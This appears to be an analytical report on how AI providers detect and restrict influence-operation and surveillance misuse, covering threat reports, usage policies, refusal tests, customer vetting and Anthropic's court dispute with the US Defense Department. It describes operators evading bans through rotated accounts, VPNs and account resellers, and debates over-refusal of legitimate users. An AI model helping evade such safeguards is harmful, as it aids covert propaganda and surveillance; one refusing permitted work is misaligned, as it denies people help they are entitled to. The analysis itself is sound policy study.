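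In both cases the model refused an openly harmful request, but the ordinary work around it continued. Most of that work would look harmless out of context. Advertising agencies rewrite articles every day, and the Kenyan marketer used the same template to promote shops. These jobs were deceptive because the client was hidden, and a model usually has no information about who the client is.

The bans stopped Claude's part in each operation, but their effects differed. The Bangladeshi program requested 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time from Claude, so it needed a working account. Its owner had rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects more attempts. The Malaysian fake-account software is more like Lakana 360, because its owner can keep running the code Claude wrote.

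Banned users also move to competitors. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to a user OpenAI had banned the year before. The Kenyan marketer who was the subject of the tip had instead returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier ban.

A refusal can have the same result. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described a province that had 300 operators and had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen.

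### How many people saw the results

The anti-Takaichi campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. The most-watched copy of its video had four views, and its most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user also reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments. That figure probably doesn't understate the unit's success, since officials rarely do so when reporting to superiors.

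Anthropic's commercial cases look similar. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles investigators identified drew little visible response.

Operators got far more views when they already had an audience. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The same model wrote all six tweets at the same time, so this small comparison suggests that the text mattered less than who posted it.

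The same applies to newspapers and broadcasters. Another Russian user's articles appeared on African news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. The operation's largest Facebook page, by comparison, had about 3,000 followers. The Central African coordinator had a daily slot on FM radio.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the operation with the widest reach so far. This Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. Some of these falsehoods spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied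 them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this operation 5, the first time it had given that rating. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them generate campaign content, so the model probably contributed little to the operation's success.

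The Iranian operation in the same report used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

Views and ratings measure how far a message travelled, not whether it persuaded anyone. They are also a poor measure of harassment, which can work even if only the target sees it. The Chinese user's reports described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and hostile posters near the homes of another critic's family, and claimed that some targets had stopped speaking out. OpenAI could not confirm that effect, but it found an account that had posted an obituary for Jie in August 2023. In October 2023, Voice of America's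 Chinese service reported that false claims of his death had spread online in August.

### What providers can and cannot know

A provider sees planning and drafts that social media companies never see, but it usually can't track an operation once the user copies the output elsewhere. It also can't see what the same user does with a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Anthropic relies on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers to find out what happened next. For example, it could not confirm whether the testimony ghost-written for the Emirati operation reached its intended audience.

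Outside research sometimes changes a company's assessment of an influence operation. In 2024 OpenAI rated the Russian operation Stop News a 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert their content. OpenAI then lowered the rating to 2.

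Several of the most striking numbers come from the users. The figure of 6,388 profiles is the Iranian unit's own claim, and the millions of views and likes that the Malaysian platform supposedly produced come from its own dashboard. The unit and the platform's operators both had reasons to impress a customer or a superior.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and it is fair to call all of them atypical. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how common such work is or whether it is growing. In 2025 OpenAI thought its Chinese surveillance cases reflected individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions, whereas Anthropic's 2026 report describes a security bureau with its own AI manual. Chinese agencies may have adopted the technology in the meantime, or the two companies may have caught different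 people.

Commercial interest may also affect which findings a company publishes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed a Chinese-origin campaign against new data centres in the United States. OpenAI needs these data centres for its business, so publishing the finding serves its interests, though the finding may still be accurate.

AI companies are more likely to detect careless users. The Iranian propagandists hid their location but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. An intelligence officer who submits the same material without explanation is harder to identify, and the reports can't show how many such people the companies miss.

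Outsiders can check some of the evidence, such as published website addresses and posts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* named the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* then reported that at least three of the council's current or former experts were on the institute's list, and that none of them had heard of it. Only the provider can see account records, however. The attributions in these reports are plausible and often detailed, but in most cases the public has to trust the provider's link between an account and a government.

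### Sanctions on influence firms

The surveillance control lists do not cover influence services. Their entries describe tools that intercept, extract or search communications data, and the EU's catch-all rule applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance. An agency that writes articles for fake news sites does not collect anyone's messages. The Malaysian platform profiled voters, but it used census and electoral data, so it probably falls outside the lists too.

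Governments would struggle to write an export control list entry for influence work. A fake newsroom uses the same web hosting, translation and scheduling software as any publisher. It deceives readers by hiding its sponsor, which a technical description of a product can't capture.

States have instead sanctioned the people and firms involved. The EU listed two Moscow companies behind Doppelganger, Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023. The US Treasury froze the assets of both companies and their heads in March 2024. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* mentions the American sanctions in its account of OpenAI's May 2024 report. Like the measures against Intellexa, these sanctions cut the firms off from banks and Western suppliers, including AI companies, without requiring governments to define a propaganda tool.

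A sanctioned operator can still open an account under another name, so the legal ban may matter little in practice. Researchers whom OpenAI cites were already describing Rybar, for example, as a sanctioned Russian actor in September 2025. Anthropic likewise found that its four state-media users were supplying sanctioned outlets. These users used VPNs, which disguise a person's location, or hid their identities in other ways, so checking names against a list would probably not have caught them.

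Sanctions are likely to hurt a commercial agency more than a state broadcaster, because the agency needs paying clients and a bank. Anthropic named LKM and BBS, which gave governments a lead they might not have found themselves. A government that wanted to sanction either firm would still need its own evidence or access to the account records Anthropic has kept private.

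## What AI providers forbid and what their models refuse, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic could ban LKM without a sanctions order because everyone who uses Claude has to follow the company's usage policy. Such policies were already standard in 2023, when researchers reviewed ten leading developers. All ten published lists of permitted and prohibited uses but disclosed little about how they applied them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). There is still little evidence of how often models follow these rules, and most of it concerns elections rather than surveillance.

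### Consent, purpose, legality and technique

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* sets conditions for using an open-weight model. The table lists the main surveillance rules in all four policies and what each rule depends on.

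| Provider | What it forbids | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tracking people "without that person's consent", including their online activities and associations | Consent of the person watched |
| Anthropic | Unmasking people or compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm" | Purpose |
| Anthropic | Making interception tools "without authorization of the system owner" | Consent of the system's owner |
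| Anthropic | Picking out content to censor for a government | Purpose and type of customer |
| OpenAI | Monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information "without their authorization" | Consent of the person watched |
| OpenAI | "Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Technique |
| OpenAI | National security, police or intelligence work "without our review and approval" | Purpose and OpenAI's approval |
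| Google | Content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Consent of the person watched |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Collecting or inferring private information without a right to do so under "applicable law" | Legality |

Four of these nine rules depend on consent, which few export controls mention. An EU government can license an interception system for a police force that gets a warrant before each wiretap, even though the suspect has not consented. Read literally, Anthropic's and Google's rules forbid such wiretaps, so they are stricter than any export control. The companies loosen the rules through exceptions, some for governments.

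Anthropic's rules also differ in whose consent they require. A mobile operator owns its network, so it could authorise a tool that reads its customers' messages and still comply with Anthropic's rule on interception tools. It would break the separate rule on tracking, which requires the customers' own consent. An older Anthropic help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is less clear. It forbids using AI agents to monitor people "without notification or consent", which could mean that an employer only has to tell its staff.

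A security agency might upload a thousand public posts and ask a model to sort their authors by political leaning. Anthropic's tracking rule covers this. OpenAI bans classifying people by "inferring sensitive attributes", which probably covers it even though the posts are public. Google's one-line ban on monitoring probably applies too. Under Meta's terms, it depends on whether the agency has a legal right to draw such inferences. A government can give itself that right by passing a law, so a legality test protects dissidents least in countries where the police have the broadest legal powers.

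Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 required users to have the "rights and consents required by applicable laws", but the equivalent clause for Llama 4 no longer mentions consent. Meta also considers requests from researchers and government agencies to use Llama for prohibited purposes. An agency can download the model and use it for those purposes without asking, and Meta may never find out.

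The leading Chinese open-weight models come with even fewer conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence in April 2025. Both are standard open-source licences that do not restrict surveillance or propaganda, so a police force could use either model to compile a watch list of dissidents without breaching its licence.

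OpenAI's ban on real-time biometric identification is one of the few provider rules that depend on technique alone. It is probably among the easiest for a model to apply because the request usually has to name the technique. It is also less likely than the intrusion software definition to restrict ordinary work, since programmers rarely need to identify strangers in a crowd.

### Anthropic's new surveillance wording

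Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, describes most of its changes as clarifications. The company added examples based on misuse it had seen over the previous year, including in surveillance and influence operations.

Two rules in the surveillance section closely fit those cases. The tracking rule covers "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live monitoring, so it still applies when a customer uploads last month's posts. Another rule forbids customers to "build, improve, or enhance" the surveillance capabilities of other systems. The Malian platform would fall under that rule, because Claude wrote code for it but the monitoring ran on local machines.

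The section exempts journalism, authorised security research, content moderation, and legal research by police and courts, as long as the work doesn't serve a purpose the section prohibits. This condition is circular, because a reporter who follows a minister's yacht to find out who pays for it is tracking someone's property without consent, which the section prohibits. Anthropic presumably wants to allow such reporting, since the exemption would otherwise have little point, but the wording doesn't specify how far the exemption extends, so the model has to infer it.

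### Deceptive campaigns

Anthropic already prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, but the relevant rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It brought them together in a new section after finding that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run such networks. The section covers commercial deception as well as political deception, and it forbids customers to:

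- run fake people, media outlets or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it
- hide who is paying for content meant to influence the public or officials
- spread content through sites that only appear to be independent of one another
- plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on
- build or sell tools and services for any of this

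The last rule applies to suppliers such as the firm behind the Malaysian fake-account software. A customer who has Claude write a sales brochure for such a service breaks the rule even if Claude never writes a fake post.

Unlike an export control list, a usage policy can prohibit deception itself. Google's policy, for example, uses the words "in order to deceive" in four of its rules. But the provider still has to detect the deception, which it can rarely do from a single request.

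### Personalised political messages

The previous version of Anthropic's policy prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new version drops this ban. A campaign may now use Claude to write to pensioners about heating bills and to students about rent, as long as the campaign does not deceive them or break the rules on privacy and tracking.

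Anthropic describes the change as a refocusing of its elections section and says it has refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy. The new version does not restrict honest persuasion, but it still forbids deceptive practices such as false election information, fake endorsements and mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin.

OpenAI has kept a much broader ban. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids customers to produce campaign messages at scale, tailor them to different groups of voters, or decide which voter should get which message. The ban applies even if a person reviews every message before it goes out. Campaigns may still use the models to draft a speech, plan events or analyse polling for internal use. OpenAI wants the ban to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

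There is a good case for Anthropic's approach. Campaigns wrote different letters to different voters long before AI, and a ban on tailored messages hurts an honest local candidate with no staff more than a national party with a large budget. But this targeting relies on profiles of individual voters, which a campaign could also use to decide whom to discourage from voting. Tailored messages also make it harder for voters and journalists to notice a candidate's contradictory promises.

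OpenAI's rule is also easier to enforce. A model can often detect from the request that a customer wants 5,000 versions of a campaign email, but it usually can't detect whether the campaign is honest.

Anthropic also removed automatically generated content for publication from its list of high-risk uses. According to Rijo, the previous version required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. An automated news site no longer has to do either, but it still breaks the policy if it hides its sponsor or publishes false stories.

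### Suspicion and prior approval

Rijo also notes that the 2025 version let Anthropic suspend a customer "if we learn" of a violation, whereas it can now act "if we suspect" one. Anthropic has also added warnings to its list of responses. EU member states are split between much the same two thresholds in the catch-all rule for exporters.

The lower threshold suits a company that rarely has proof, but it makes it easier to suspend an innocent customer. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by stating that an automatic block does not by itself mean the customer has broken a rule. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

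OpenAI's rules have come to resemble licensing again. According to the changelog at the end of its policy, developers once had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets. That ban was based on technique and would look strange today. OpenAI dropped the wait for approval in October 2022. That November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

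Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for national security, police and intelligence work. Companies that resell direct access to its models also need approval. The reseller requirement is sensible because resellers in the spyware trade have often hidden the real buyer. However, an agency can still open an ordinary account without disclosing its purpose, much as FinFisher allegedly served its Turkish customer without applying for a licence.

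### What the tests measured

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on how often models follow such rules. One test used 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic education material. Another used simulated conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step.

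| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 single requests, half harmful and half legitimate | 100% appropriate | 99.8% appropriate |
| Simulated influence-operation conversations | 94% appropriate | 90% appropriate |

Sonnet's score on the single requests works out to about one mistake in 600. Opus made no mistakes on 300 harmful requests, which by a standard statistical rule suggests a true failure rate below about 1 per cent. That estimate applies only to similar requests, because Anthropic wrote the prompts, though it based them on how people actually talk to Claude about elections.

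In the simulated conversations, the models failed 6 and 10 per cent of the time. These results are more relevant to the misuse cases, where operators usually worked with Claude over many messages. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations, so it is unclear how precise the percentages are. It says that extra monitoring and its own standing instructions further reduce the risk once the models are in use.

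Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting along the way. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a web version of part of the company's technical report on its model Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios scored against 70 success criteria. The fully trained model refused both from the start and completed almost nothing. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic concluded that even these models would need substantial human direction, and outside evaluators supported that conclusion for Mythos Preview.

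The refusals are reassuring only about obvious requests, because the test tasks plainly broke Anthropic's policy. Real operators, such as the Kenyan marketer, are often less obvious. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), nearly all the misuse it describes involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, two of which include models that did well on the election tests. These findings are consistent because the tests used requests written to be harmful, while the threat reports describe people whose purpose was often unclear.

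*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, an audit by the company NewsGuard (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15 per cent of the time when auditors asked about them as ordinary users would. It cited Russian state-affiliated media every time, compared with 4 per cent of the time on similar questions in seven audits over the previous year. The auditors did not ask for propaganda, so the results show a failure to recognise unreliable sources and do not measure how often Claude would help a propagandist.

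### How many legitimate users a refusal affects

In October 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Anthropic reported that about 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke its election rules (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). If both percentages apply to the whole sample, that is roughly 1,275 conversations about elections and five violations.

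Even a low rate of over-refusal can outweigh the misuse it prevents. On these figures, if Claude wrongly refused 1 per cent of the legitimate election conversations, it would turn away about 13 people to stop at most five. That might be worthwhile if one of the five was running a network like the Bangladeshi one, but most of the people refused would have done nothing wrong.

The count of five is probably too low. It includes only violations that Anthropic's analysis could detect, and a well-disguised influence operation would look like marketing. The sample also comes from the consumer app, but a firm running a thousand fake accounts is more likely to connect its software to the model directly.

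Anthropic's 300 legitimate test requests are useful for checking over-refusal, but they cover campaigning and civic education. They don't test how Claude responds to a journalist who wants to identify the owner of a fake news site, or a researcher who needs sample propaganda to train a detector. An influence operator or a police unit might want the same help.

### Surveillance has hardly been tested

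There are no comparable figures for surveillance. Anthropic's election tests don't cover it, and NewsGuard's audit concerns false claims. Nobody has published a large test of how often leading models agree to compile a dossier on a dissident, match phone numbers to names or infer religion from someone's posts. It is also unknown how often they refuse legitimate work in this area, such as checking an activist's phone for spyware.

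The published threat reports can't show whether Claude refuses 10 per cent of surveillance requests or 99 per cent, because they describe customers who got far enough for an investigator to notice them. Someone who asked Claude for a dossier, got a refusal and left would probably not appear in a report.

This makes it impossible to tell whether the new surveillance wording has changed anything. Anthropic could compare how its models respond to a fixed set of surveillance requests, including legitimate ones, before and after 12 November, but it would have to publish the results. An outside researcher could run a similar test on OpenAI's and Google's models.

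### What one request leaves out

A licensing officer and a model may have to judge the same project with very different information.

| What matters | Licensing officer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | A technical description of the finished product | The part the user is working on, and perhaps other files |
| Who will use it | A named end user, whom an embassy can check | Whatever the user chooses to mention |
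| What they will use it for | A signed declaration | Usually a guess from the wording |
| The customer's record | Reports from other agencies and past refusals | Public information, if it knows the customer's name |
| Time to decide | Days or weeks | Seconds |

An export licensing officer can send an application back with questions. A model can also ask questions, and an honest answer might settle the matter, but the model can't check what the user says. If it accepts every claim to be a journalist, a police analyst can get help by making the same claim, and if it rejects them all, the journalism exemption is useless. Anthropic lets some customers apply for adjusted safeguards, but the two programmes its policy names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

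Programming requests are harder still, because a surveillance platform consists largely of ordinary parts such as databases, search pages and login screens. If a user asks only for the search page, the model has little evidence that it is for surveillance.

A single warning sign is not enough to justify a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 users who want help with phone records is building a surveillance system, and that a certain feature is five times as common in surveillance systems as in other software. Only about one in 2,000 users who ask for that feature would then be building a surveillance system. A model that refused all of them would turn away about 2,000 legitimate programmers for each surveillance developer it stopped.

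If the same project had six such features, and they were independent, the probability would rise to about 61 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real features are not independent. For example, a phone company's fraud team may want several of them at once. Even so, a provider can learn much more by looking at a whole project than by judging each request separately.

A model can reasonably refuse a few requests without knowing who the customer is, such as the one to remove the warrant check from the Malian platform. To judge requests for most of the other code in such a platform, it would need facts about the customer that the requests don't include.

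## Who may use the models, 2025 to 2026

AI providers learn a few facts about customers before their first request, such as their country, a company's owners and sometimes the name on a passport, and use them to reject some customers. These facts help little when the customer is a government. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department went to court after failing to agree on what the department may do with a model.

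### Countries, owners and identity documents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve. Neither serves China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

A customer can get around country restrictions with a VPN or a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to stop the use of subsidiaries by barring companies controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in such a region. Anthropic argued that governments there can force companies to share data with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude for military work or to train competing models.

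The ownership rule and the November 2026 American rule on data-centre chips both target rival states, and neither depends on a customer's record of surveillance. Anthropic serves Egypt, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates, and the French agency LKM and the Turkish firm BBS would presumably also have passed the ownership test.

Identity checks target customers who open many accounts. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to submit a person's government ID before they can build software on some of its most advanced models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such a check would have slowed the Bangladeshi operator who went through 29 Claude accounts, but it would reveal little about a police analyst, because his passport is genuine and doesn't mention his job.

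Providers check users more carefully when a model has unusually dangerous abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI began to offer verified security professionals easier access to its models for cyber work. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but considered it too dangerous for public release. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Selecting customers is the closest providers come to export licensing, because they know who wants the model and why, but it is practical only for a small number of customers.

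Many customers never deal with the provider. Some buy access from a cloud company such as Amazon, which asks first-time users of Claude to describe their intended use. Others use an app that another business built on the model. The providers' terms make these intermediaries responsible for their own customers, so the checks are only as thorough as each intermediary makes them. Resellers in the spyware trade have long exploited the same weakness.

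### Resold accounts and excluded users

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers, which made the companies' requests harder to detect.

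These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors. If they are even roughly right, a police unit in China doesn't need to invent an identity, because it can pay a reseller that has thousands. Several users in Anthropic's threat reports worked for Chinese agencies and reached Claude despite the country list.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would reduce the company's revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Two months after Anthropic announced the rule, the programming tool Trae, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, stopped offering Claude, so programmers in supported countries also lost access to Claude through Trae.

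People in the excluded countries are arguably harmed most. A reporter in Hong Kong who wants help checking a suspicious file for spyware cannot open an account without breaking the rules. American sanctions on Iran created a similar problem. In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the US Treasury widened an exemption for communication software and cloud services to help Iranians get around censorship and surveillance. An AI provider could make a comparable exception, but it would have to distinguish reporters from officers posing as reporters.

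### Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's version of the usage policy was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

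Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It supplied the model to the department or its contractors and could not see what they asked it to do. The limits therefore worked like an end-user certificate without inspections.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

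Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. Better models could remove the objection to weapons use, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance because it is mostly about the law.

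The department objected to a company having any say over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander would have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation.

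Michael's other example is weaker. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department he did not object to it.

### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened either to exclude the company as a national security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

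Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

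Negotiations continued, however. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". According to April press reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to want a new contract with Anthropic or to let agencies use Mythos.

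### Two courts and two laws

Each designation had to go to a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
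| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

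The majority in Washington held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no conflict with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they disagreed with her about the government's reasons. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential.

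The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The majority in Washington answered that Anthropic decides through training what each new version will do, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Both points are correct, but the department tests each new version before using it, so it would probably find an unwanted refusal in ordinary tasks, though perhaps not in a rare wartime situation.

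Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. The designation under the 2018 law therefore still kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for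 the department, whatever happened to the San Francisco ruling.

### The terms other companies accepted

The department had alternatives to Claude, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace it on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to a BBC report summarised by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but too many systems contained Claude.

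OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February deadline. The parts it published allow all lawful purposes and refer to existing surveillance law and the department's policy on autonomous weapons. After protests, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also kept the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters.

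xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard without public conditions. Google's agreement reportedly states that its models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

| Company | Limit on domestic surveillance | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans | Disputed |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, within a clause allowing lawful uses | Mainly the department, though OpenAI runs its own filters |
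| Google (reported) | A statement of what the model is not intended for | The department |
| xAI (reported) | Only the law | The department |

OpenAI's amended wording is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be on a mass scale. But the word "intentional" could allow collection that happens to include Americans. The wording's effect also depends on whether OpenAI would act on a breach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave staff little reason to expect that it would. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, he told them that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

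Customers reacted more strongly to the agreement than they usually do to contract terms. Techdirt reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate the day after OpenAI announced the deal, and that Claude rose to the top of Apple's app store. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to appear to refuse, but few customers can judge whether the clause it signs would prevent any use of its models.

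### Elected governments or suppliers

The case for leaving the decision to elected governments starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change surveillance law, and courts can strike it down. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters could do nothing if the next supplier refused in order to protect a political ally or a large customer. A government that buys from ten suppliers would also have to track ten sets of private rules. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can debate and amend it in public, whereas Anthropic and the department negotiated largely by private email. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington majority took this view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

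The argument for letting suppliers refuse some uses is that the law often permits surveillance that no agency previously had the staff to carry out. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published letters in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, and a Defense Department official wrote that he knew of no law requiring a court order for such purchases. An agency with a few hundred analysts can read only a small part of the records it buys, but a model could read them all and profile every person in them, with no change in the law. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, raised this combination of bulk data and AI in a brief to the Washington court. Congress may take years to respond, but in the meantime a supplier can refuse to let its models be used this way.

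A supplier can decline a job without governing if the buyer can go elsewhere and the supplier doesn't decide individual operations. Anthropic's two limits meet this test fairly well, since the company disclosed them in advance and the department replaced Claude in about seven months. The suggestion that officials call the company for exceptions fails the test, because Anthropic would have been deciding whether particular missions could go ahead. Refusal would also become a form of governing if every capable supplier adopted the same limit, because together their refusals would have the same effect as a law, without a legislature having passed one.

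The department has the same right to decline, and it could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with companies outside the dispute. Export licensing has no equivalent. A licensing authority can forbid a sale, but a company with a licence is still free to refuse the customer, as NSO says it did after its own reviews.

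If these are the only two choices, protecting the supplier's right to decline seems better, mainly because a government loses so little when a supplier declines. But the right is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic's refusal moved the work to other companies and there is no public evidence that it prevented any surveillance.

### Surveillance at home

Export controls do not help with this dispute because they apply only to sales abroad. Governments wrote them assuming that the dangerous buyer was in another country.

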